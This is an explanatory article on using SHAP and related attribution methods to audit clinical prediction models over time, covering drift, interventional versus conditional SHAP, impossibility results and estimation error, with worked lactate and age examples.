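# Whether SHAP and Other Post-hoc Explanations Are Stable Enough to Audit Clinical AI Over Time

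## What an explanation audit of a clinical model tries to establish

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's record or scans to estimate how likely an event is, such as sepsis or death after surgery. Many of these models combine so many inputs that nobody can tell directly why a particular patient scored high, so developers apply a separate method to the finished model to produce a post-hoc explanation of its outputs. For patient records, this is often a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to a prediction. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a popular way to compute these numbers. An explanation audit checks a model by comparing its explanations across dates, versions or sites.

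Suppose a hospital has used a model for a year to score inpatients' risk of deterioration. At launch, lactate (a substance in the blood that tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen) ranked first among the model's inputs by SHAP, and age ranked second. Now age ranks first. No ward has complained about the scores, and the outcome data needed to check the model's accuracy are still incomplete. Someone on the data team has to decide whether to leave the model alone, look for a fault in the laboratory feed, retrain the model, or tell the wards to stop using it. Based on the new ranking alone, any of these could be the right choice.

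### From one patient's SHAP values to a ranking

The arithmetic comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In SHAP the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the distance between one patient's prediction and the average prediction. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, describe the calculation as a sequence. Start with no information about the patient, reveal the inputs one at a time, credit each input with the change in the model's expected output when it appears, and average that credit over every possible order. For input *j* out of *D* inputs, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaSHAP*, write the average as

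$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\binom{D-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the full set of inputs and *S* is any subset of *F* without *j*. In ordinary SHAP, *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output given only the inputs in *S*. The missing inputs take their values from the background data, which are the reference patients SHAP uses as a baseline for measuring a feature's contribution. The weight in front of the bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *j*.

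In a hypothetical model with two inputs, lactate and age, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of deterioration rise by 0.5 for each mmol/L of lactate and by 0.02 for each year of age. The background means are 2 mmol/L and 60 years. For a 70-year-old patient with a lactate of 4 mmol/L, revealing the lactate adds 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1.0 to the log-odds, and revealing the age adds 0.02 × (70 − 60) = 0.2. The order makes no difference because the two effects add. The SHAP values are therefore 1.0 and 0.2, and their sum, 1.2, is the difference between the patient's log-odds and the background average. Her odds of deterioration are about 3.3 times those of a patient with mean lactate and mean age.

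Averaging over orders matters only when inputs interact. For example, the model might add a further 0.3 to the log-odds whenever lactate exceeds 3 and age exceeds 65. If the background is a single patient with a lactate of 2 at age 60, lactate now contributes 1.0 when it comes first and 1.3 when it comes after age, so its SHAP value is the average, 1.15. Age's SHAP value, calculated the same way, is 0.35, so each input receives half of the extra 0.3.

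All of this concerns one patient. To get a ranking for the model, analysts compute the values for many patients, drop the signs and average. Here is the additive version of the model again, with three patients:

| Patient | Lactate | Age | SHAP value, lactate | SHAP value, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 70 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| B | 1 | 40 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| C | 2 | 85 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Average magnitude | | | 0.50 | 0.37 |

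Lactate ranks first when absolute SHAP values are averaged across patients. If the signs were kept, the values for patients at raised and lowered risk would cancel each other out. Lundberg and colleagues point out a drawback of this averaging, which is that it blends the size of an effect with how many patients have it. An input that dominates the score of a few patients can therefore rank low, and an auditor who watches only the top of the list would miss problems with that input.

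Researchers already track average SHAP values over time. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, a study of emergency department admissions during COVID-19, proposes averaging SHAP values over fixed periods to check feature importance regularly. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* plots the monthly average magnitude of SHAP values for each variable in EuroSCORE II, an established surgical risk score.

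### Other explanations an audit could compare

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also produces feature attributions. It makes many randomly altered copies of a patient's record, runs the clinical model on each, and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. The slopes of the simple model are the feature attributions.

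For images, the usual counterpart is a saliency map, which colours each pixel or region of a scan by its influence on the model's output. Many versions compute this influence from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a pixel's value changes. A radiologist can then check whether the map highlights the suspicious lesion or a marker in the corner of the film.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of a case, usually as close to the original as possible, for which the model gives a different output. If the alarm threshold is 0.5 below patient A's log-odds, the alarm would clear if the patient's lactate were just under 3. It would also clear if the patient were slightly more than 25 years younger, although clinicians can't change a patient's age. Even this small model allows more than one counterfactual for the same patient, so auditors have to decide which one to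 track.

### Changed inputs, changed functions and changed results

A locked model is one whose parameters stay fixed after release. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five professional societies tell users to expect the performance of locked models to decline as imaging equipment, acquisition software and patient populations change. An updated model gets new parameters from time to time. For example, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* retrained a model every quarter across a six-year test period, then pooled the SHAP values into a single ranking for the whole period. That ranking is a reasonable summary of what drove the predictions, but it cannot show whether one quarter's version used the inputs differently from the next.

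Patients and medical practice change whichever sort of model is in use. Data drift is a change over time in the distribution of the inputs, and concept drift is a change over time in how the inputs relate to the true outcome. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, call the corresponding differences between any two datasets covariate shift and concept shift. Their example of covariate shift is a model that learned from elderly patients and now scores younger ones, with the diagnostic logic unchanged. Their example of concept shift is a revision of clinical guidelines that changes the label for the same findings. They classify a change in how common the outcome is, as in an outbreak, separately.

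Explanation drift is a change over time in the distribution of a model's explanations across a population. A single patient's explanation also changes during a hospital stay, as it should when her condition changes. If patient A's lactate falls from 4 on Monday to 2.5 on Tuesday, lactate's attribution falls from 1.0 to 0.25 because she is getting better. Kim and colleagues designed DeltaSHAP to explain such changes, since a sepsis probability of 40% is good news after 70% but bad news after 10%. It divides the difference between two consecutive predictions among the newest measurements. An auditor comparing two periods has to exclude these changes, for instance by using only each patient's first score after admission. Otherwise, if a hospital starts scoring patients more often late in their stay, its SHAP averages will change even though neither the patients nor the model has changed.

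Someone looking at the new ranking could be asking whether the inputs have changed, whether the function that turns inputs into scores has changed, or whether accuracy or benefit to patients has changed, and each question needs its own evidence.

Whether the inputs have changed is the easiest question to settle, and it does not require SHAP. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model with 48 inputs to choose chronically ill patients for nursing follow-up. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports that in mid-2023 Clalit's input monitoring detected a shift in lactate dehydrogenase, a blood enzyme, caused by a new test kit in use since March. The team simulated the effect by running the model with and without a correction, and found that most patients' scores would have barely changed. After 18 months, absolute risk scores would have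 moved by more than 0.1% for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1% for about 1%.

An auditor can check whether a locked model's function has changed by running a stored set of cases through it again and comparing the outputs, but this can miss a fault in the data reaching the model. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, by Faust, Wilson and colleagues, describes such a fault in Control Tower, a Mayo Clinic model in use since 2018 that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. The monitoring team noticed a gradual decline in tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage. Clinicians were still ordering the tests, but the practice had adopted a new laboratory code that did not occur in the training data, so the results no longer reached the model. The model's parameters had not changed, and a replay of old cases would have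 missed the fault because old records carry the old code. The team fixed it by linking the new code to the existing input, without retraining the model. When a model is updated, its function changes on purpose, and the auditor wants to know whether the new version uses the inputs acceptably. That is harder to judge because of model multiplicity, the existence of several models with similar accuracy that use the inputs differently.

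Patients would care about a model's accuracy and benefit, but these are the slowest things to measure. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, note that outcomes such as death or a second cancer can take a long time to occur. Treatment also distorts the measurement. When staff respond to an alert and prevent a crisis, the alert looks like an error, so the better the model works, the faster its measured performance seems to decay. Accuracy also doesn't guarantee benefit, because an accurate score helps nobody if no one acts on it. Stanford Health Care therefore monitors the two separately, alongside the system's technical integrity, as Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*.

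Much of SHAP's appeal for monitoring is that it can be calculated without waiting for outcomes. It also weights each shift in an input by how much the model uses that input, which a plain chart of laboratory values does not. The Mayo team's dashboard took a rougher approach, listing each feature's drift next to an importance score from the original training (not a SHAP value) so that analysts could look at influential features first.

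The lack of outcome data also limits the audit. Feng and colleagues argue that a shift in the importance an existing model assigns to its inputs indicates only that the inputs have changed. If the wards adopt a drug that harmlessly raises lactate, more patients will have high lactate and its average SHAP magnitude may well rise, even though lactate has become a worse guide to deterioration. If instead the relation between lactate and deterioration changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same, a locked model with fixed background data will give the same distribution of SHAP values as before, so the audit will not detect the change.

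SHAP can also be applied to a model's loss, the measure of its error, so that the explanation takes outcomes into account. Lundberg and colleagues did this in a retrospective simulation on hospital records, using a model that predicted how long a procedure would take. The input for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, reduced the error at first but increased it later, after new technology and staffing changed the length of the operations that treat the condition. This method comes much closer to checking accuracy, but like any accuracy check it has to wait for outcomes. Procedure lengths are available the same day, whereas predictions of five-year survival can't be fully checked for five years.

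Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose testing for data change and performance loss as separate statistical hypotheses. On that view, the hospital's new ranking counts as evidence about data change, unless someone can show that it is linked to performance.

### What a usable signal needs

Such a link could make the ranking worth acting on, but only if the explanations have three properties. The first is repeatability, which is how closely explanations agree when the same model and patient are explained again. A team cannot interpret how far the values moved in a year without knowing how far they move between two runs on the same day. Repeatability depends partly on the algorithm. Methods that work on any model generally estimate SHAP values from random samples. Lundberg and colleagues built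 TreeExplainer, which computes the values exactly for models made of decision trees and so has no sampling error. Exact computation removes only that source of disagreement, however, and the values still depend on choices such as the background data.

The signal also has to be sensitive to changes that matter, and comparisons between hospitals offer some encouraging evidence that it can be. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, a survey, describes work by Song and colleagues, who trained a model for acute kidney injury at one US site and tested it at six others. Losses of accuracy generally occurred alongside marked disparities in feature importance. However, this is an association across sites, and differences between the hospitals may explain both. Accuracy can also be measured in different ways. AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the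 outcome above a random patient without it, can hold steady while the predicted risks become inaccurate. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven kidney injury models over nine years in which this happened. An explanation audit that tracked AUROC well could still miss these errors.

Lastly, the signal must raise few false alarms. Hospital data vary with the season and the case mix, and even a perfectly repeatable SHAP value will reflect that variation. The standard tool for this in industrial quality control is the control chart, which plots a statistic over time and triggers an alarm when it leaves a preset range. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with a false alarm rate of 0.05 per chart, a change introduced at the 30th patient set off an alarm at the 35th. Wider limits would generally mean fewer false alarms but a longer delay. More charts also mean more false alarms. Control Tower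 has 126 features, and the Mayo dashboard marked a feature red at a significance level of .05, so about six would be expected to turn red even if nothing had drifted. Rankings are even more sensitive, since two inputs with nearly equal averages can trade places because of sampling noise alone.

Analysts cannot decide from statistics alone how large a change deserves a response. Faust and colleagues call this one of the more subjective parts of monitoring, since one analyst may dismiss a 5% shift in a feature that another wants to fix at once. Their team shared every shift it noticed by email and discussed whether to act. These discussions had practical consequences because, at the most serious level of the team's alert protocol, clinical staff had to stop using the tool until a fix was in place.

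## Why an attribution can change when the model has not

Before a team can decide whether to respond to a shift in lactate's SHAP value, it has to work out what changed. Linear models are a good place to start because their SHAP values reduce to a short formula whose parts can change independently.

### Four sources of change

Suppose the model's output is a constant *b* plus a weight β times each input *x*, and let μ be an input's mean in the background data. Interventional SHAP, one of the method's two main versions, fills in missing inputs with background values and ignores any correlation with the known inputs. When the model knows only the inputs in *S*, its expected output is

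$$v(S)=b+\sum_{k\in S}\beta_k x_k+\sum_{k\notin S}\beta_k\mu_k$$

Revealing input *j* replaces β<sub>j</sub>μ<sub>j</sub> with β<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub> and leaves every other term alone, whatever the order, so the SHAP value is

$$\phi_j=\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)$$

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) derives this formula for independent inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen et al., 2020) notes that interventional SHAP gives the same result when the inputs are correlated.

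Estimating the values by sampling adds an error *e*. If primes mark the values at a later audit, the change in an attribution is

$$\phi'-\phi=(\beta'-\beta)(x-\mu)+\beta'(x'-x)-\beta'(\mu'-\mu)+(e'-e)$$

An attribution can therefore change because the model, the patients or the background data changed, or because of estimation error. Only the β′ − β term comes from a change in the model.

In the hypothetical lactate model, the weight is 0.5 and the background mean is 2, so patient A, with a lactate of 4, gets an attribution of 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1.0. If the team refreshes the background data and the mean rises to 3, her attribution falls to 0.5 × (4 − 3) = 0.5. If the team instead keeps the old background and retrains the model, and the weight falls to 0.25, her attribution also falls to 0.25 × (4 − 2) = 0.5. An auditor who sees only the attribution cannot tell whether the background data or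 the model changed.

Looking at more patients helps. Here are lactate's SHAP values for all three patients:

| Situation | Patient A (lactate 4) | Patient B (lactate 1) | Patient C (lactate 2) | Average magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Background mean rises to 3 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.67 |
| Weight halves to 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | 0.0 | 0.25 |

The new background subtracts 0.5 from every patient's attribution, while the halved weight moves every attribution towards zero. An audit that keeps only a ranking loses this information. Halving lactate's weight cuts lactate's average magnitude from 0.50 to 0.25, below age's 0.37, so age ranks first. A younger reference group can also put age first, without any retraining. If the mean age in the background falls from 60 to 35, age's average magnitude rises to 0.60 and passes lactate's 0.50. Either change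 would produce the ranking that puzzled the hospital's data team.

Refreshing the background every quarter can hide a real shift. If every patient's lactate rises by 1 and the background mean rises with it, the differences *x* − μ stay the same, and so do the attributions, even though every patient's log-odds of deterioration have gone up by 0.5.

When inputs interact, the background value of one input also affects the attributions of others. In the version of the model that adds 0.3 to the log-odds when lactate exceeds 3 and age exceeds 65, patient A's lactate had a SHAP value of 1.15 against a single background patient aged 60. If the background patient is 70 instead, with the same lactate, the value rises to 1.3, because the age condition now holds even when the background patient's age replaces hers.

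An auditor can separate these causes by storing the old model, patients and background data, then recomputing the attributions while replacing one of them at a time. If several have changed, the amount assigned to each depends on the order of replacement. For example, halving the weight and raising the background mean to 3 together reduce patient A's attribution from 1.0 to 0.25. Replacing the model first assigns 0.5 of the drop to the model and 0.25 to the background, and replacing the background first reverses these amounts. If the model is locked and the background data and software settings are fixed, any change beyond estimation error must come from the patients.

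### Concept drift leaves prediction attributions unchanged

Concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged does not show up in a locked model's attributions, because the formulas do not include the true outcome. This also holds for nonlinear models, since *v*(*S*) is always an average of the model's own outputs.

Suppose the background average corresponds to a 10% risk of deterioration. Patient A's log-odds are 1.2 higher, so the model gives her a risk of about 27%, which is correct at launch. A year later, better treatment has halved the true effect of lactate without changing anyone's measurements at the time of scoring. The true risk for a patient like her is now about 18%, but the model still outputs 27%, with SHAP values of 1.0 for lactate and 0.2 for age. A chart of those values would stay flat while the model overestimated the risk of everyone with high lactate.

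Charts of the predictions would also be flat. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) notes that two popular detectors of concept drift, ADWIN and the Page-Hinkley test, assume that outcome labels are available, and that teams without labels have tracked the distribution of predictions as an ad hoc substitute. The confusion arises partly because some of that literature uses "virtual" concept drift to mean a change in the inputs alone, which is the only kind that tracking predictions or attributions can detect.

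Attributions can change without any loss of accuracy. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) reports that Amazon and Google both offer monitoring of feature attributions in their machine learning platforms and interpret changing importance scores as a possible sign of declining performance. It also warns that a shift in an important feature need not hurt a model that is robust to it. If a hospital starts admitting more patients with sepsis, lactate's average attribution will probably rise, but the predictions can remain accurate as long as a given lactate level still indicates the same risk.

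### Interventional and conditional SHAP

Conditional SHAP, which some papers call observational SHAP, is the other main version. It replaces missing inputs with values typical of patients who share the known ones. For a patient with known inputs *x*<sub>S</sub>, the two definitions are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$$

Here $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the inputs outside *S*, drawn from the background data without regard to *x*<sub>S</sub>.

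The choice makes a large difference when inputs duplicate each other. Suppose a hospital measures lactate on a bedside blood gas analyser and again in the main laboratory, and the two results always agree. Both are standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a patient has the value *z* on each. Model A's score is the analyser result, and Model B's is the laboratory result.

Interventional SHAP assigns *z* to the analyser result and 0 to the laboratory result in Model A, and the reverse in Model B. Under conditional SHAP, either result determines the other, so whichever is added first receives all of *z* and the second receives 0. Averaging over both orders gives each result *z*/2 in both models. If a retrained Model B replaced Model A, interventional SHAP would move all the credit from the analyser result to the laboratory result, while conditional SHAP would show no change.

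In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) work through a binary version of this example and conclude that conditional SHAP is conceptually wrong because it credits an input that the function ignores. They want SHAP to measure how the model's output changes when someone changes its inputs, regardless of the patient's biology. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, contrasts their view with that of Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer the conditional version for risk management. Aas and colleagues object that interventional SHAP runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, which can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features.

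Models A and B give the same score to every patient the hospital has ever seen, and interventional SHAP distinguishes them only by testing patients whose two lactate results disagree. An auditor responsible for data feeds would want to know which model is running, even though that distinction could be called an artefact. If the laboratory adopts a code that the model does not recognise, as happened with troponin at the Mayo Clinic, Model B loses its only input while Model A keeps working.

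The artificial cases used to compute attributions can also make them unreliable. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with an engineered input that is the product of two others. Body mass index poses a similar problem, since interventional SHAP can combine one patient's height and weight with another patient's index. The model has learned nothing about such combinations, so retraining could change its output for them, and therefore the attributions, without changing its predictions for real patients. Kumar and colleagues also cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on artificial ones, which made the explanations look fair.

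Conditional SHAP also depends on the background data, through the correlation between inputs. If the analyser and laboratory results are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the laboratory input that Model A ignores gets an attribution of ρ*z*/2. If the correlation falls from 1 to 0.6, perhaps because the laboratory samples now arrive hours later, that attribution falls from 0.5*z* to 0.3*z* for a patient whose two results still agree, even though neither the model nor the patient has changed.

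Chen and colleagues argue that neither interventional nor conditional SHAP is right in general. As an example, they used US health survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Interventional SHAP gave no credit to body mass index, which the model did not use. Conditional SHAP gave it some, at the expense of the model's actual inputs, because body mass index correlates with them.

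They then compared the versions on two tasks. For a logistic regression that predicted loan defaults, they set each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values, and the predicted risk fell far more when interventional SHAP ranked the features. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined a drug response, conditional SHAP recovered more of the true genes from a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the rest. Switching to an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated inputs, also helped interventional SHAP reflect the correlations. The developer's training method can therefore matter as much as the auditor's choice of explanation.

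For an explanation audit, the choice follows from the question:

| Audit question | Suitable version |
|---|---|
| Has an update changed which inputs the model uses? | Interventional, with stored patients and fixed background data |
| Does the score depend on one particular laboratory feed? | Interventional, followed by a test with that feed removed |
| Does the score reflect a characteristic that the developer left out, such as ethnicity? | Conditional, with that characteristic among the explained inputs |
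| Which measurements carry information about the outcome in these patients? | Conditional, as evidence about the data |

Chen and colleagues note that a plain correlation analysis can also find the proxies for left-out characteristics. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting each Shapley value into parts that together unify the two versions, which avoids having to choose between them.

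Auditors should also record which version their software computes, because the method's name doesn't specify it. Kumar and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP, a sampling method for any model, uses the conditional definition in its theory but an interventional approximation in its code. Janzing and colleagues mention that the developers of the SHAP package had changed TreeExplainer to match the interventional approach. If a hospital upgraded its software across such a change, its attributions could change suddenly.

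### What an attribution reveals about a model's behaviour

Even when the auditor has fixed the background data and chosen the right version, inferring the model's behaviour from an attribution can be no better than guessing, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024). Auditors usually make such inferences, for example by taking a positive value for lactate to mean that more lactate would raise the score, or a value near zero to mean that the model ignores it.

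Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction for the patient and the average prediction. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate functions of each input, every input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

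They set the problem up as a diagnostic test. An auditor wants to know which of two behaviours a model has when one input varies within a set distance of a patient's value, such as rising or falling, and sees only the attribution. Sensitivity and specificity are the test's worst-case success rates over all models with each behaviour. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

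and an auditor who ignored the attribution and flipped a coin would do as well.

The result assumes that the input can vary around the patient's value and that some of the background data lie outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the patient's value with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

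The proof works because the attribution depends on the model's output for background patients, who may be nothing like the patient in question. Imagine two models whose only input is lactate, with a single background patient at 2 mmol/L. One model's score rises by 0.5 per mmol/L throughout. The other's rises by 1.5 between 2 and 3 mmol/L, then falls by 0.5 per mmol/L. At a lactate of 4 mmol/L, both scores are 1.0 above the background patient's, so both attributions are 1.0. But if the patient's lactate rose slightly, one score would go up and the other down. Two models can also behave identically near a patient and still give her different attributions, because their outputs differ at the background. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the attributions alone whether an update has changed the model's behaviour near the patient.

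This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined how often attributions fail. For a simple family of one-input polynomials with a randomly drawn coefficient, they show that the sign of the attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could identify the direction of an effect, or which inputs the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

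None of the eight datasets contained patient records or medical scans, and all the models were neural networks. Boosted trees, which are often used to model patient records, produce step functions, which the theorem as stated does not cover. But redrawing the two lactate curves as step functions would leave the same ambiguity, so using trees probably does little to avoid the problem.

If a model is known to be linear, dividing patient A's attribution of 1.0 by her distance of 2 from the background mean gives the weight of 0.5. The gradient also reliably predicts the effect of a sufficiently small change in an input.

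For everything else, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. If its output can change by at most *L* per unit of input, and an auditor wants to detect a response of at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, testing *n* random values gives no false positives and a sensitivity of

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations give 92% sensitivity for a single input. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together, and ten inputs require an estimated 20,000 for a sensitivity over 90%. A hospital could apply this to lactate by running stored patient records through the old and new versions of the model with slightly higher and lower lactate values. The altered records would still need to be clinically plausible, since a direct query can also describe a patient who could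 not exist.

### Objections to Shapley values as measures of importance

Kumar and colleagues raise a further problem with sharing credit at all when inputs interact. Suppose a score equals standardised lactate times standardised age, and the two are independent in the population. Knowing only one input does not change the expected score, so SHAP splits the score equally between them, however extreme one of them is. For a patient whose score is 0.6, SHAP assigns 0.3 to each input.

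Suppose the data team now lists lactate twice among the explained inputs because it arrives under two laboratory codes. Under conditional SHAP, age's share rises to 0.4 and each copy of lactate gets 0.1. Age now has a larger share than both copies of lactate combined, although the function gives every patient the same score as before. Kumar and colleagues use the general form of this example to show that two fairness audits of one function can disagree. They also list questions that people use explanations to investigate, including whether the data pipeline contains an error and whether the model relies on spurious correlations. In their view, Shapley values can help start an investigation but do not clearly answer any of these questions directly.

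Chen and colleagues reply that having two versions of SHAP is not an irreconcilable problem, since each is meaningful in its proper setting. This is a good answer to the dispute over correlated inputs, but it helps less with the product example, where both versions give the same equal split.

In a harsher criticism based on logic, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant input and nonzero for an irrelevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) defines an input as relevant if it occurs in at least one rule that explains the prediction and has no unnecessary conditions. It proves that an irrelevant input can outrank a relevant one in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

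SHAP can assign zero to the feature that determines a result. Under one simple triage rule, patients already in intensive care get priority 1, while other patients get priority 0 if their blood pressure is normal and 4 if it is abnormal. If the four combinations of intensive care status and blood pressure are equally common, the average priority is 1.5. For an intensive care patient with normal blood pressure, intensive care alone determines the priority, yet her SHAP values are 0 for intensive care and −0.5 for blood pressure. Intensive care gets 0 because revealing it first lowers the expected priority by 0.5, revealing it second raises it by 0.5, and SHAP averages the two.

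In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values for explainability are "fundamentally flawed" and suggest that the calculation counts some sets of inputs it should leave out. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) includes constructed cases where an irrelevant input has the largest score. The critics have since proposed a repair in *The Explanation Game* (2025), which keeps Shapley values but redefines the scores.

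One defence of the triage result is that SHAP explains why the patient has priority 1 rather than the average of 1.5, not what guarantees priority 1. This defence works only if users know which of these questions they are asking. *Null importance* (2026) shows formally that the meaning of a zero attribution depends entirely on the value function. If that function measures prediction error, an input that adds nothing to the full model can still get a nonzero value because it helped in smaller sets of inputs that lacked a better one. An auditor who wants proof that a model ignores a variable should vary that variable and check whether the output changes.

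### A theorem about rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, examine how correlated inputs are ranked when a developer retrains a model. They prove in four lines that if a class contains models that order some pair of inputs in opposite ways, no ranking can at once match each model, stay the same across all of them and order every pair. For example, a ranking that matches Model A puts the analyser first and one that matches Model B puts the laboratory first, so a single fixed order must be wrong about one of the models.

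The theorem is sound, but its conclusion is close to its premise, which requires one ranking for models that differ. It does not apply to a locked model, which is a single function. The paper's numerical claims are weaker. In two simulations with the same correlation (0.9) and the same difference between two inputs' true effects (0.2), the order of the inputs flipped in 48% of comparisons in one and never in the other. The paper also claims that conditional SHAP does not solve the problem when the two inputs have equal effects, but the experiment used the SHAP package's interventional mode, which the paper acknowledges is not a definitive test.

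Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions of many retrained models and reporting ties between interchangeable inputs. The average describes what models of this type tend to learn from the data, but a hospital runs only one such model. An average over 25 others could show a tie between the analyser and the laboratory when the deployed model depends entirely on one of them. Adding up the attributions within a correlated group takes less computation. The two lactate inputs together get *z* in both models, so the total stays the same when the model swaps one for the other but changes if it shifts from lactate to age. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives some theoretical support for grouping. It proves that attributions to single inputs fail even for very simple functions with one correlated group, and it gives a positive result for grouped attributions. An auditor who reports the group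 total should also keep the individual values, because they would show a new dependence on a single feed.

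## Repeat explanations of the same model and patient

When a team uses SHAP twice to explain a locked model's prediction for the same patient, the model's parameters and the patient's measurements are the same in both runs. Any difference in the SHAP values comes from the background data or from estimation error, and the team can measure both on the day the model goes live.

### Where the randomness comes from

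An exact SHAP value requires the model's expected output for every subset of the inputs. Eight inputs have 256 subsets, 16 have 65,536, and the 48 inputs of Clalit's model have about 280 trillion. Kernel SHAP usually evaluates only a sample of them, filling in the missing inputs from the background patients to get *v*(*S*) for each sampled subset *S*. It then fits a linear regression in which each input adds a fixed amount whenever it is in the subset:

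$$v(S)\approx v(\varnothing)+\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j,\qquad w(S)=\frac{D-1}{\binom{D}{|S|}\,|S|\,(D-|S|)}$$

Here *w*(*S*) is the weight of subset *S* in the regression. The method forces the fit to be exact for the empty set and the full set, so the estimates add up to the right total even when the individual values are wrong. A regression on all subsets gives the exact Shapley values.

Sampling subsets causes error only when the model's inputs interact, because otherwise an input contributes the same amount to every subset. In the lactate model with an interaction between lactate and age, patient A's lactate contributes 1.0 or 1.3, depending on whether her age is already known. A simple estimator that picks an order at random gets one of these two numbers, so each draw misses the true value of 1.15 by 0.15. The average of *n* draws has a typical error of 0.15/√*n*, or 0.015 after 100 draws,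 and halving the error takes four times as many draws. Kernel SHAP's sampling error shrinks at the same rate. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) added confidence intervals and a test for when the estimates have settled, so analysts don't have to guess how many samples they need.

The samples can be small in practice. Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, used Kernel SHAP with 300 sampled subsets and 30 background patients to explain a 79-input model that predicts arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. Fixing the software's random seed can make such a run repeatable, but each repeat will contain the same error. Fixing the seed may not even make the run repeatable. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that the seed had no effect on which subsets Kernel SHAP sampled in their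 tests.

Tree SHAP avoids this error by using the branches of each decision tree to account for every subset exactly. Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, applied it to random forests (averages of many decision trees) on four public healthcare datasets, and the values reconstructed the models' scores exactly. That check does not test the choice of background, because the average prediction changes with the background and exact values still add up to the patient's score.

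LIME's results vary between runs because each run generates new altered copies of the patient's record and fits a new line to them. The error in the slopes also shrinks with the square root of the number of copies. But more copies can't remove a second source of variation. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a tutorial, warns that the results depend on the size of the neighbourhood and on how the software alters the record. Suppose a score rises by 1 for each mmol/L of lactate up to 4, then stays level. For a patient with a lactate of 5, copies between 4.5 and 5.5 give a slope of 0, while a large number of copies spread evenly between 3 and 7 consistently give about 0.16.

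### Three ways to compare two explanations

Whether two explanations count as similar depends on the measure. Top-*k* overlap is the share of the *k* highest-ranked inputs that appear in both. Some researchers use the Jaccard index instead, which divides the number of shared inputs by the number that appear in either list. Rank correlation compares the whole order. Spearman's version runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one, and without ties it equals

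$$1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{D(D^2-1)}$$

where *d*<sub>j</sub> is the difference between input *j*'s two ranks. Euclidean distance ignores ranks, and is the square root of the summed squared differences between the attributions.

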